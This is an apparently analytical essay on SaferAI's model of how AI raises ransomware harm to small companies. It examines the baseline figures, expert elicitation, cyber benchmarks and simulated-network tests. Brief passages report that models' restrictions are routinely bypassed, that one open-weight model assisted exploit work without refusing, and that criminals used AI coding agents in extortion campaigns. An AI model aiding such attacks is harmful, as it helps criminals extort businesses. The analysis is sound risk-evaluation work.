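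To measure uplift, the evaluator has to hold defences the same with and without AI for the attackers. Suppose attackers' AI increases successful attacks by 20% whether or not a company has the monitoring. If half of companies have it, the attackers' AI would raise the group's successes from about 9.6 to 11.5 a year, an uplift factor of 1.2. Comparing 11.5 with today's 12.8 would suggest that AI had made the attackers less successful. That comparison is useful for predicting whether ransomware will increase, but it combines the effects of the attackers' AI and the defenders' AI.

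## What does the scenario predict without AI, and which assumptions move the result most?

Without AI, SaferAI's model has ten groups making about 2,000 attempts a year on small companies. They complete 128 attacks and cause about $102m of harm. The number of groups is the least certain of the four factors, with a range from one to 40.

### From 700 affiliates to ten groups

Nobody publishes a count of ransomware affiliates, so Murray and colleagues estimated the number from indirect evidence. They assumed there were about 80 operators, based on counts of active ransomware groups that ranged from 68 to 95, but assigned affiliates to only eight of them. They gave 150 affiliates to each of the three largest operators, which accounted for 53% of attacks according to one source, because LockBit had 193 at its peak. They gave 50 to each of the other five, for a total of 700. To estimate how many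 of the 700 fit the scenario, they multiplied by four proportions in turn.

| Affiliates that | Share | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| are ten-person groups | A third, rounded down | 200 |
| attack companies of the right size | 40% | 80 |
| use double extortion | 40% | 32 |
| break in with an exploit | 29% | About 10 |

The figure of 700 leaves out affiliates of the other 72 operators. If each of those operators had just five affiliates, there would be 360 more, and the scenario would contain about 14 groups. But affiliates can work for several operators at once, so some of the 700 may have been counted twice.

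The last share, 29%, is the share of attacks in Sophos' data that began with an exploited weakness, but SaferAI uses it as the share of groups that break in this way. The two are equal only if each group always breaks in the same way and all groups carry out the same number of attacks. But a group may exploit a firewall one week and log in with a stolen password the next.

If all 32 groups used exploits in 29% of their 200 attempts, each would make 58 exploit attempts. The total would be about 1,900, close to SaferAI's 2,000. But an evaluator who corrected the number of groups to 32 and left the exploit attempts at 200 each would more than triple the estimated harm. The distinction also affects uplift, because AI that makes exploits easier could lead existing groups to use them more often, and some of the new attacks would then only replace attacks by other routes.

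A survey of victims also provides little information about failed attempts. If exploits worked half as often as other ways of getting in, they would make up about 45% of attempts but 29% of successful attacks.

SaferAI's range of one to 40 groups comes from lowering or raising the first three shares together. This probably makes the range too wide, because all three are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. But both ends use the same 700 affiliates and 32% exploit share, so the range doesn't reflect uncertainty about those two figures.

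### Why 200 attempts?

There are few records of failed attempts because attackers publicise their successes and victims can report only the attacks they notice. Published totals usually count something other than attempted attacks. One source that Murray and colleagues found gives 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. That would be about 450 a day for each of the roughly 3,000 affiliates they estimate, so the figure probably counts individual emails or scans.

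They estimated the number of attempts per group in three indirect ways:

- **Working time.** Ten people have time for about 150 attempts a year.
- **Past successes.** Three or four successful attacks per person per year, with 10% of attempts succeeding, suggested 350 attempts for the group.
- **Motivation.** A group might need one ransom a month to keep going. If 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of those victims pay, 12 ransoms take 400 attempts.

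Murray and colleagues chose 200, giving the most weight to working time. A plain average of the three estimates would be 300 and would raise the total harm to $154m. Their weighting seems right, since the motivation estimate describes what a group would like to achieve, which may be more than it can. Their range runs from 75, a little over a third of the chosen value, to 500, which is above all three estimates.

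### The $102m total

Multiplying the four factors gives the baseline:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8m ≈ $102m a year

The $102m result multiplies the most likely value of each factor, so it differs somewhat from the expected harm, which requires the mean of each factor. The two values differ when a range extends much further up than down. If there were a one-in-four chance of one group, an even chance of ten and a one-in-four chance of 40, the most likely number would be ten but the mean would be about 15. Using the mean for that factor alone would raise the harm to about $156m. Murray and colleagues point out that the $102m is a simple multiplication. For their main results, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from each factor's range many thousands of times and multiplies each set.

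### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others at SaferAI's values. Most of the ranges are SaferAI's own, but those for double extortion and exploits come from the spread of published figures.

| Assumption | SaferAI's value | Range tested | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | $10m to $410m |
| – share of affiliates that are ten-person groups | About 30% | 10% to 50% | $31m to $164m |
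| – share attacking companies of this size | 40% | 25% to 50% | $61m to $123m |
| – share using double extortion | 40% | 30% to 96% | $72m to $225m |
| – share breaking in with exploits | 29% | 18% to 32% | $61m to $102m |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 75 to 500 | $38m to $256m |
| Chance of running code, one of the nine uncertain steps | 50% | 20% to 90% | $41m to $184m |
| Harm per successful attack | $0.8m | $0.35m to $1.9m | $45m to $243m |

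The number of groups moves the result most, by a factor of 40 across its range. The number of attempts moves it by a factor of about seven, and harm per attack by a factor of about five. The chance of success is harder to compare because it combines nine uncertain steps whose errors may partly cancel. If those errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a factor of about 12.

Murray and colleagues simulated all nine scenarios and judged instead that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, based on how much the spread of possible totals changed when they fixed one factor. That may be true across the nine scenarios, but in the SME scenario's baseline, the number of groups contributes the most because of the ranges they chose.

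Setting every factor to its low value at once gives a total of about $29,000 a year, and setting them all high gives about $16bn. Neither is a realistic forecast, because each would require a dozen independent errors in the same direction.

The share of groups using double extortion deserves the closest look because published figures vary so much. Murray and colleagues list sources that give 96%, 93% and 83%, but these count every attack with data theft, including those without encryption. Another source found that criminals also stole data in 30% of encryption attacks. Murray and colleagues chose 40%, which is the share of attacks with a second method of extortion that may not be data theft. They reasonably call this the most directly usable figure, but using 83% instead would give about 19 groups and nearly double the harm, to $195m. In the insurer Coalition's 2025 claims, 70% involved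 both theft and encryption, and using that share would give 16 groups and $164m.

SaferAI itself argues that double extortion suits organised groups, which also suggests a figure above 40% for ten-person groups. Recent changes may lower the figure, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) reports that the two most active gangs, Qilin and The Gentlemen, have both carried out attacks without encryption.

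The other shares may have fallen since SaferAI chose them. Using the newer figure of 18% for exploited weaknesses, from Sophos' survey, would leave about six groups. The 40% for company size relied partly on a 2023 finding that 39% of victims had $10m to $50m in revenue. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that, in data up to March 2026, the largest share of victims had $50m to $100m in revenue.

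### Two inconsistencies in the number of attempts

The estimates of 350 and 400 attempts assume that 10% of attempts succeed, but SaferAI's final figure is 6.4%. At that rate, the group needs about 550 attempts to match past successes and 625 to get 12 ransoms. If SaferAI had kept its weights for the three estimates, it would have chosen about 250 attempts instead of 200, and the total would be $128m.

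But the corrected figures are also harder to believe. Six attackers working five days a week have 1,560 person-days a year, so 550 attempts would leave less than three person-days for each, while SaferAI's breakdown of the work averages 4.25. The correction gives more reason to distrust these two estimates than to raise the figure of 200.

The historical estimate also includes two unnecessary steps. It divides the number of successful attacks by a success rate to get attempts, and the risk equation then multiplies attempts by a success rate to get back to successful attacks. If an evaluator uses the same rate both times, it cancels out. Thirty-five successes per group, ten groups and $0.8m per success give $280m, whether the rate is 6% or 10%.

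The second inconsistency, which matters more, is that an affiliate is a group in the count of actors but one person in the historical estimate. If LockBit's roughly three victims per affiliate per year are a group's total, a 6.4% success rate implies about 50 attempts a year, a quarter of SaferAI's figure, and the harm falls to about $26m. Murray and colleagues also estimate about six attacks per affiliate per year for RansomHub, another large brand, by assuming it had as many affiliates as LockBit. Using six instead of three would imply about 94 attempts a year and $48m in harm.

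LockBit's totals make the per-person reading hard to defend. If ten-person groups made up the same share of its 190 affiliates as in SaferAI's count, there would be about 54 of them. With 35 successful attacks each, they would have hit about 1,900 victims a year, but LockBit had only about 625 recorded victims a year from affiliates of every size. Even SaferAI's final figure of 13 successes per group would give about 700. The records surely omit some victims, but they would have to omit a lot of them for the per-person reading to hold.

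### How independent are the sanity checks?

Murray and colleagues checked their baseline in two ways. First, they calculated what the attackers would earn. Each group's $2.1m a year comes to $210,000 per person, of which they think perhaps $150,000 remains after costs. That is about five times the assumed legal salary of $30,000, and well below the earnings of the convicted LockBit affiliate who extorted $1.9m. They consider this income plausible.

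Assuming 200 attempts a year gives a plausible income, but so do very different numbers. With 50 attempts, each member would earn about $42,000 a year after the operator's 20%, which is still more than the legal salary. With 500, the group would take in $528,000 per person before the operator's cut, still less than the convicted man's average of about $630,000 a year. This check provides little support for 200 because anything from 50 to 500 attempts would pass it. It also doesn't test the number of groups or the recovery costs, which make up most of the harm.

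As a second check, Murray and colleagues scale the scenario's ransoms up to all affiliates and compare the result with Chainalysis's worldwide total of $813m for 2024. The scenario's ten groups take about $20m a year and contain 100 of the assumed 3,000 people, so multiplying by 30 gives $600m.

The number of groups cancels out of this comparison. With 40 groups instead of ten, the scenario would have 400 people taking $80m, and scaling up to 3,000 people would still give $600m. The check therefore can't detect an error in the shares that reduced 200 groups to ten. It tests the income per person, which is the same figure as in the first check, and the estimate of 3,000 people, which is based on the same assumed 700 affiliates.

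The worldwide total is also uncertain, since Computing reports that Chainalysis's figure of $820m for 2025 may eventually exceed $900m. But the check still rules out some combinations of assumptions. If there are 700 affiliates and a ten-person group makes 50 attempts a year, the same calculation gives about $150m, far below any of these totals, so either groups attack more often or there are more of them.

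The expert review of the baseline was not fully independent either. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a finished model may pull an expert's own estimates towards it. They suggest having several experts build models separately and then agree on one, which would be a better test but cost more.

### What newer counts add

The number of ransomware groups has grown since SaferAI settled on 80. Check Point counted 85 active groups in *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* (2025) and 117 a year later, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). The ten largest groups accounted for 49% of victims in the third quarter of 2026, down from 71% in the first quarter. SaferAI counts only the affiliates of the biggest operators, so its method now misses a larger share of the crime than it used to.

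Other companies' counts differ partly because they cover different periods. Searchlight Cyber found 124 groups active at some point in 2025 but only 93 in the second half of the year, according to Rowe's *Ransomware report*. Black Kite counted 146 by June 2026, up from 105 a year earlier. It puts a group's average lifespan at 4.9 months, down from over a year in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report* (2026). When brands appear and disappear this quickly, a yearly count can be much higher than the number operating at once.

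These counts don't automatically change SaferAI's result, because the 80 operators aren't in its calculation. Scaling up the 700 affiliates in proportion to the rise from 80 brands to 117 would increase the total to about $150m, but more brands don't necessarily mean more attackers. NCC Group, a security company, says that recent newcomers may include experienced affiliates, brokers or developers from older gangs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026) quotes the company's advice to call them "newly observed brands rather than entirely new threat actors".

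Nord Security's researchers think that the founder of The Gentlemen ran one of Qilin's top affiliate crews, fell out with Qilin over an unpaid share and started his own service, offering affiliates 90% of each ransom. A split like this adds a brand without adding any criminals. The Hacker News' *Ransomware's Fragmentation Reaches a Breaking Point While LockBit Returns* (2025) also attributes many of the small new operations to former affiliates.

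The number of attacks doesn't reliably follow the number of brands either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Victim Numbers Rise, Despite Drop in Active Extortion Groups* uses data from the security company ReliaQuest to report that listed victims rose by 50% in the last quarter of 2025, while the number of active groups fell.

Victim counts may be a better guide to the number of affiliates. Searchlight counted 7,458 victims on the gangs' leak sites in 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). If each affiliate had three to five victims a year, as LockBit's did, there would be about 1,500 to 2,500 affiliates, compared with SaferAI's 700.

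Leak sites are a poor record of attacks, though. Gangs may not list victims who pay quickly, and they sometimes exaggerate or invent attacks. The research company Comparitech counted 2,627 attacks in the third quarter of 2026, but victims had confirmed only 247 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). Other companies' totals for the same quarter ranged from 2,381, reported in Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026), to Nord Security's 2,894. One gang, DeadLock, listed most of its victims in a single batch in July, apparently of older cases.

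If the higher number of affiliates is roughly right, SaferAI's scenario may assume too few groups and too many attacks per group. With 2,000 affiliates, the same shares and 50 attempts per group, the total would be about $73m. That is not far from $102m, because the two errors would partly cancel out.

They would not cancel in an estimate of uplift, because experts judge AI's effect on each factor separately. A group that makes 200 attempts a year is already working at or beyond its estimated capacity, so AI that saves time could let it attack more companies. A group that makes 50 attempts when it has time for 150 must be limited by something other than time, perhaps a shortage of suitable victims or worry about the police, so saving it time might change little.

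### Why the no-AI baseline is getting harder to observe

The baseline assumes attackers have only AI that can't solve any of SaferAI's test exercises. Murray and colleagues argue that their older data fit this because in May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench. But that is five exercises, so the AI available in 2024 could already do more than the baseline allows. Several of their figures, including the ransom, the recovery cost and the 29% for exploits, come from surveys published in 2025. Criminals may have gained little from AI by then, in which case the error is small.

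Newer data are harder to use because AI may already have affected them. NCC Group linked a 23% rise in claimed attacks in October 2026 to criminals using AI to find weaknesses, and Infosecurity Magazine gives AI as a possible explanation for the record third quarter. Nord Security instead attributes much of the growth to attacks that skip encryption, which take less time, and to gangs recovering from police action. All of these explanations could be partly true, but a count of victims can't show how much each contributed. The number of groups is also hard to interpret, since Searchlight claims that AI is already making it easier for less specialised groups to enter the business.

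In an invented example, attackers carry out 100 attacks in 2023 and 150 in 2026. Without AI, changes in policing and in the gangs' methods would have brought the 2026 total to 125. The true uplift from AI is therefore 150 divided by 125, or 1.2. An evaluator who uses the 2023 total as the baseline will get 1.5 and credit AI with all the growth. One who mistakes the actual 2026 total for the no-AI baseline and multiplies it by 1.2 will predict 180 attacks, counting AI's effect twice.

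Older data are less affected by AI but describe a different criminal market. Murray and colleagues warn that sources more than a year old may be out of date. An evaluator can keep 2023 as the starting point and adjust it for changes that have little to do with AI, such as the closure of a major gang. But no one can get the 125 in the example by counting. As more criminals use AI, experts will have to estimate the baseline as well as the uplift, and the baseline will need an uncertainty range that reflects this.

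## How is AI's contribution estimated once the scenario is fixed?

Experts estimate the scenario's factors again, assuming that the ten-person group has an AI system of a stated ability. Everything else stays the same, including the victims and their defences. SaferAI describes the AI by the hardest security exercise it can solve, then asks for estimates such as the group's chance of breaking in with that AI.

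### What SaferAI asked its experts

Murray and colleagues treat the AI as able to solve an exercise if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The experts assume that the AI can also solve all the easier exercises and usually fails at harder ones. They can also infer what else such an AI could do. For example, a ransomware gang rarely needs to solve a cryptography puzzle, but an AI that can solve a hard one can probably also work out why a command failed on a victim's server.

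For the SME scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and level of AI, the experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. This format comes from the IDEA procedure (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which aims to reduce overconfidence. The experts first made their estimates alone, then discussed them in an online workshop run by experienced forecasters, and then gave final estimates alone, with 50 sets of estimates in each round.

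To limit the work, SaferAI didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. That excluded four of the nine uncertain steps: finding valuable data, collecting it, keeping in contact with the hacked machines and copying the data out. The chance that all four succeed is only 59%, so perfect AI help with them would multiply the group's overall success rate by 1.7. The model can't include any of that increase.

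Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, played five simulated experts with different specialities. Murray and colleagues prompted it to break each exercise into steps and judge their difficulty before estimating anything. They used a single round because a second made little difference, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. They had some evidence that this kind of check works, because when they falsified three of the 12 baseline probabilities in another review, the expert objected to all three.

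### From a test score to a level of AI

The exercises come from two benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a program or cracking a code. Its designers ranked the exercises by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses flaws in real software that companies had paid people for reporting. SaferAI used the version in which the AI has to find the flaw itself. BountyBench doesn't rank its exercises by difficulty, so Murray and colleagues had an AI rank them and asked a human expert to check part of the ranking.

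Murray and colleagues report results for the best AI of October 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that "saturates" the benchmarks, or solves practically everything in them. The first AI's ability is harder to define because real AI systems don't solve exercises in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result they knew of came from OpenAI's Codex, which found five of the 47 flaws. Ranked from easiest to hardest, these were the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. They added these ranks to get 113, then looked for the longest run of ranks, starting from 1, with a sum no larger than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated Codex as an AI that can find the 14 easiest flaws.

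In fact, the AI had found only two of those 14, even with three tries at each, a much looser standard than nine successes out of ten. The experts were therefore estimating the effect of an AI that was more reliable than the real one but lacked its occasional successes with hard flaws. Those successes may be quite valuable to a group that attacks 200 companies a year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

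The Cybench level is also debatable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 99% of the easy exercises (those that took the fastest human team less than 21 minutes), 50% of the medium ones and 14% of the hard ones, so only the easy group meets the nine-in-ten standard. But the simulated experts had to assume an AI that could solve a medium exercise that took humans 43 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the experts, so it produced both the test score and the judgments about what that score would mean for crime.

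### Combining the answers

To combine the estimates, Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's best guess and range for each factor. Each draw in the Monte Carlo simulation takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert's curves, because an expert who expects AI to help a lot with one step may expect the same at others. Mixing experts' answers within a draw would let high and low estimates partly cancel out, making the total look more certain than it is.

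The width of an expert's range affects the estimated uplift, even if the best guess doesn't change. For quantities such as the number of groups, the mean of the curve is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline estimate for the number of groups has a most likely value of 10, a range of 1 to 60 and a mean of 16.8. An expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely value to 15, with a range of 8 to 22 and a mean of 15. The most likely value has risen by half, but the uplift, calculated as the ratio of the means, is about 0.9, a decrease. Something like this happened in some of SaferAI's other scenarios, where the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

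### A like-for-like comparison

Murray and colleagues report the simulated experts' most likely value for every factor in the SME scenario. They calculated the baseline success rate of 6.4% by multiplying most likely values, so multiplying the simulated experts' values the same way gives a fair comparison.

| Factor | No AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that saturates the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
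| Running code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting systems | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| The other four steps combined | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| **Overall chance of success** | **6.4%** | **11%** | **14%** |
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Share of victims who pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |
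| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| **Total harm per year** | **About $100m** | **About $260m** | **About $590m** |

With these values, late-2025 AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.7 and total harm by 2.5, rising to 2.2 and 5.7 at saturation. With late-2025 AI, the biggest improvement is in running code on the victim's machines. At saturation, breaking in improves most, which makes sense because the harder BountyBench exercises involve the kind of flaw that lets an attacker into a system.

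The small changes mean little. An AI that saturates the benchmarks can do everything the late-2025 AI can, so no factor should become less favourable to the attackers, yet the estimated share of victims who pay falls from 34% to 30%. Since the estimates can move four percentage points in the wrong direction, a rise from 80% to 82% for encryption is weak evidence of a real effect. The estimates for the four steps that SaferAI didn't ask about also rise slightly, presumably because of how it fitted the curves. Keeping them at their baseline values would put the overall chances of success at about 10% and 13%.

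### Why the table also contains 1.6%

In Murray and colleagues' simulation, the most likely value for the overall chance of success with late-2025 AI is 1.6%. This can't be compared directly with the baseline of 6.4%, which is the product of the most likely values for each step, while 1.6% is the most likely value of the product. These can differ greatly, so the lower figure doesn't show that AI made the group less successful.

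Imagine an attack with two steps. For each one, an expert thinks there is a 60% probability that the group's success rate is 80%, and a 40% probability that it is only 20%. The most likely success rate for each step is 80%, and 80% of 80% is 64%. But there are two ways for one rate to be high and the other low, which makes that combination the most probable:

| Success rates of the two steps | Overall success rate | Probability |
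|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 64% | 36% |
| One 80%, the other 20% | 16% | 48% |
| Both 20% | 4% | 16% |

The most likely overall rate is therefore 16%, a quarter of the 64% that comes from multiplying the most likely rates. With nine uncertain steps, the gap can easily be as large. The table has no comparable baseline figure, so it can't show whether 1.6% is a rise or a fall.

For total harm too, it is safer to compare the simulated figures with each other than with SaferAI's baseline. The most likely harm in the simulation with late-2025 AI is $103m a year, almost identical to the baseline of $102m, so a reader could wrongly conclude that AI added nothing. Between late-2025 AI and saturation, the most likely success rate rises from 1.6% to 4.4%, and the most likely harm from $103m to $196m.

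The expected success rate in the two-step example is about 31%, not 64% or 16%. Like the $102m baseline, the 11%, 14% and $260m in the earlier comparison are products of most likely values, not expected values. SaferAI calculates its own uplift figures from means, which account for unlikely but very harmful outcomes. With late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' estimates of yearly harm range from $9m at the 5th percentile to $1.7bn at the 95th.

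### Where the human experts disagreed

The human and simulated estimates of total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places, mostly because their estimates of quantities differed. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, were up to 70% lower. If two quantities were each 70% lower, the human total would be 11 times as large as the simulated one, even with identical probabilities.

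The human estimates were also more skewed. At least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were less harmful than the mean. A few extreme outcomes therefore largely determine the mean, and with only nine experts, one or two people may have contributed most of them.

There are reasons to be cautious about both the human and the simulated experts. One human expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as people might if they knew they were in a minority. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right because one AI played all five.

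The human and simulated experts assumed different AI capabilities. The human experts considered fewer exercises, so their estimates for late-2025 AI were for an AI that could solve a Cybench exercise that took people 11 minutes, while the simulated experts assumed one that took 43. Assuming a weaker AI should have lowered the human estimates, which makes the gap harder to explain. The human estimates aren't necessarily better, but an evaluator who has only simulated estimates should allow for those being far too low.

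### Do the exercises measure the right skills?

SaferAI matched each factor to one benchmark. It used BountyBench for the number of groups, the number of attempts, breaking in, running code and gaining administrator rights. It used Cybench for everything else. Some of the matches are poor. For example, Murray and colleagues say neither benchmark is an ideal match for spreading through a network. They chose Cybench for that factor because a few of its exercises involve several servers.

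For ransom negotiations, they chose Cybench because it includes cryptography, reasoning that better encryption might put more pressure on the victim. But affiliates can already rent encryption that works, and victims who refuse to pay often do so because of company policy or because they have backups. Many experts at the workshop felt they couldn't infer anything about negotiation from these exercises. Some noted that AIs that were good at programming used to be good at most other things too, but newer training methods can produce one that excels at technical work without writing any more persuasively. The estimates for ransom payments are therefore closer to general opinions about AI than to inferences from a test.

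Even where the subject matches, a harder exercise isn't always more relevant. Some experts thought an exercise about a common type of web server should produce more uplift for breaking in than the harder exercises that followed. SaferAI's method can't easily represent this, because it assumes ability rises along a single scale. The experts' estimates also rose more steeply with BountyBench than with Cybench. That could mean BountyBench is more relevant to crime, or that SaferAI's five BountyBench exercises covered a wider range of difficulty.

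The late-2025 level is also out of date. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has its own capture-the-flag exercises. No AI could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The exercises differ from Cybench's, so the score doesn't translate directly. Still, SaferAI's saturation estimates are probably a better guide to the AI of 2026 than its late-2025 estimates. If AI can solve nearly everything in a benchmark, the benchmark also can no longer be used to tell new systems apart.

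### Tests on simulated networks

A cyber range, or simulated computer network, tests whether AI can carry out a whole attack rather than one piece of it. AISI built one called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first AI to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

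According to AISI, a newer version of the same model finished it in six of ten attempts the following month, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be chance. But the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no AI had done before. A model's name is therefore not enough to specify the AI in a scenario, because its abilities can change between versions.

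These networks were easier to attack than most real ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that they had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the AI faced no consequences for setting off alerts. AISI is building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

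The victims in SaferAI's scenario often have nobody available to respond to an alert, so the lack of defenders in the ranges matters less here than it would for a large bank. The lack of defensive software is a bigger problem, because the ranges didn't test whether AI can get past antivirus or monitoring software. SaferAI puts the attacker's chance of running code at only 50%, largely because such software can block it.

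The results therefore can't replace SaferAI's probabilities. Without AI, its group has about a 12% chance of getting as far as spreading through the network. Nobody knows how often the same group would succeed without AI on AISI's undefended network, so comparing the 12% with six successes in ten doesn't show that AI multiplies the chance by five. The ranges are more useful for estimating how much labour AI could save. If AI can sometimes do 20 hours of expert work alone, the simulated experts' estimate that attempts would rise from 200 a year to 250 at saturation looks low. People would still have to choose the victims and negotiate with them, but they could leave much of the work inside the network to the AI.

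### Can the group get the AI?

SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to whatever the AI can do. In practice, AI companies train their models to refuse criminal requests and can block users. Murray and colleagues mention that an evaluator could multiply by the probability that a criminal gets unrestricted access, but they leave this out because people still regularly trick even the most advanced models into ignoring their restrictions.

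If evaluators include the probability that a group gets access to AI, they should multiply the added harm by this probability, not the total harm. Suppose harm is $100m a year without AI and $260m if every group has it. If half the groups get access, AI adds about $80m, which brings the total to about $180m. Multiplying $260m by a half would give $130m, which leaves out the harm the other groups cause without AI.

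Open-weight models make the assumption more realistic. Anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, so no company can cut off a criminal's access. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass.

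Attackers may not need to bypass any safeguards to use Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI and its American counterpart found that it helped with exploits and other offensive work without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models.

For an estimate about late-2025 AI, the assumption of full access therefore looks reasonable by the second half of 2026, since criminals can probably download a model about as capable by then. It is doubtful for the best closed models, at least in the first few months after release. An evaluator could state both when each level of AI first exists and when an equivalent open-weight model is likely to appear. SaferAI also assumes that a gang can use the model well, which downloading it doesn't guarantee.

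### Measuring costs, or running a trial

The Google DeepMind study behind SaferAI's list of attack types, by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), examines how much AI reduces the resources an attack requires. According to Murray and colleagues' summary, the study draws on more than 12,000 real cases involving AI to choose typical attacks, and divides each into stages. Experts identify the bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10% of the attack's total resources. The researchers then measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

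The two methods would emphasize different steps in the SME scenario. Encryption probably wouldn't count as a bottleneck because it is quick and automated, even though it fails a fifth of the time. Choosing victims takes people a lot of time but has a 100% chance of success in SaferAI's model, so doing it faster with AI can change only the number of attempts. Measuring that time directly would make the estimated number of attempts less of a guess.

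Knowing how much work AI saves isn't enough to estimate the harm, though. If AI cuts the work in each attempt by 30%, a group short of time could make 43% more attempts, while one worried about the police might make no more. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities, partly because they think these apply to more kinds of risk. For ransomware, an evaluator would benefit from estimating both probabilities and the work saved.

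A controlled trial would replace some of the estimates with measurements. Researchers could recruit security professionals, give a randomly chosen half of them an AI system, and have everyone attack copies of the same defended network. Murray and colleagues say that such studies would ideally provide the evidence, but are expensive, can be impractical, and can test only existing AI.

Measuring AI's effect on the success rate of whole attacks would take a very large trial. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.4% to 11%, researchers would need about 600 attempts with AI and 600 without. At SaferAI's average of 4.25 person-days per attempt, that is around 5,000 person-days, or nearly 20 years of work for one person, and the AI would be obsolete by the time they finished. A trial that measured how long people take at one or two steps would be much more practical.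 It would help estimate the number of attempts, which is where experts disagree most about what AI can do, but it still couldn't show how many new groups would take up ransomware.

AISI's range tests show what AI can do alone. No people attacked the same networks for comparison, so the tests are not trials of this kind and don't measure uplift, which depends on what the group can do with AI that it couldn't do before.

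### Should experts estimate the total directly?

Some critics think SaferAI shouldn't divide the question into a chain of separate estimates. They would tell experts everything known about a new AI system and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. The experts could then use far more information than two benchmark scores, and could allow for effects that the chain leaves out. For example, more profitable attacks attract more criminals, victims who lose more money spend more on security, and the easiest victims eventually run out.

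On the most likely values given by SaferAI's simulated experts, late-2025 AI raises each group's ransom income from $2.1m to about $5m a year, yet the number of groups rises only from ten to 12. An expert asked only about the number of groups might not have realised that the work would pay more than twice as well. Critics also point out that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they disagree about how the steps fit together, and the model doesn't show that disagreement.

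Defenders of the step-by-step approach reply that narrow questions are easier to answer and that the answers show where the harm comes from. Older research on expert judgment tends to support breaking a question down, although it was not about AI. Experts who estimate only the total may also each be picturing a different attack.

The objection about missing reactions seems right, but experts may not account for those reactions well in their heads either. SaferAI's experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities. Yearly damage is also a quantity with no upper limit, so direct estimates of it could vary just as widely. The objection about benchmarks is easier to answer, because an evaluator can give experts a full description of an AI system and still ask about one step at a time.

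Evaluators could use both methods. They could ask each expert to estimate the total increase in harm first, then the separate factors, and show them what the factors multiply to. If an expert expects harm to double but their factors imply a fivefold increase, they can look for a factor they misjudged or a reaction missing from the model.

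## Does the scenario match how criminals have used AI?

SaferAI's scenario only partly matches the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026. Like SaferAI's group, most criminals caught using AI wanted money and attacked whatever they could get into. But some worked alone, many logged in with stolen credentials instead of exploiting unpatched systems, and several stole data without encrypting anything.

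### The cases

The fullest accounts come from Anthropic, which can investigate how criminals used its own models. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one person who ran an extortion campaign with Claude Code, the company's AI programming assistant. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a third case, JadePuffer, which the security company Sysdig announced in July 2026 and called the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent.

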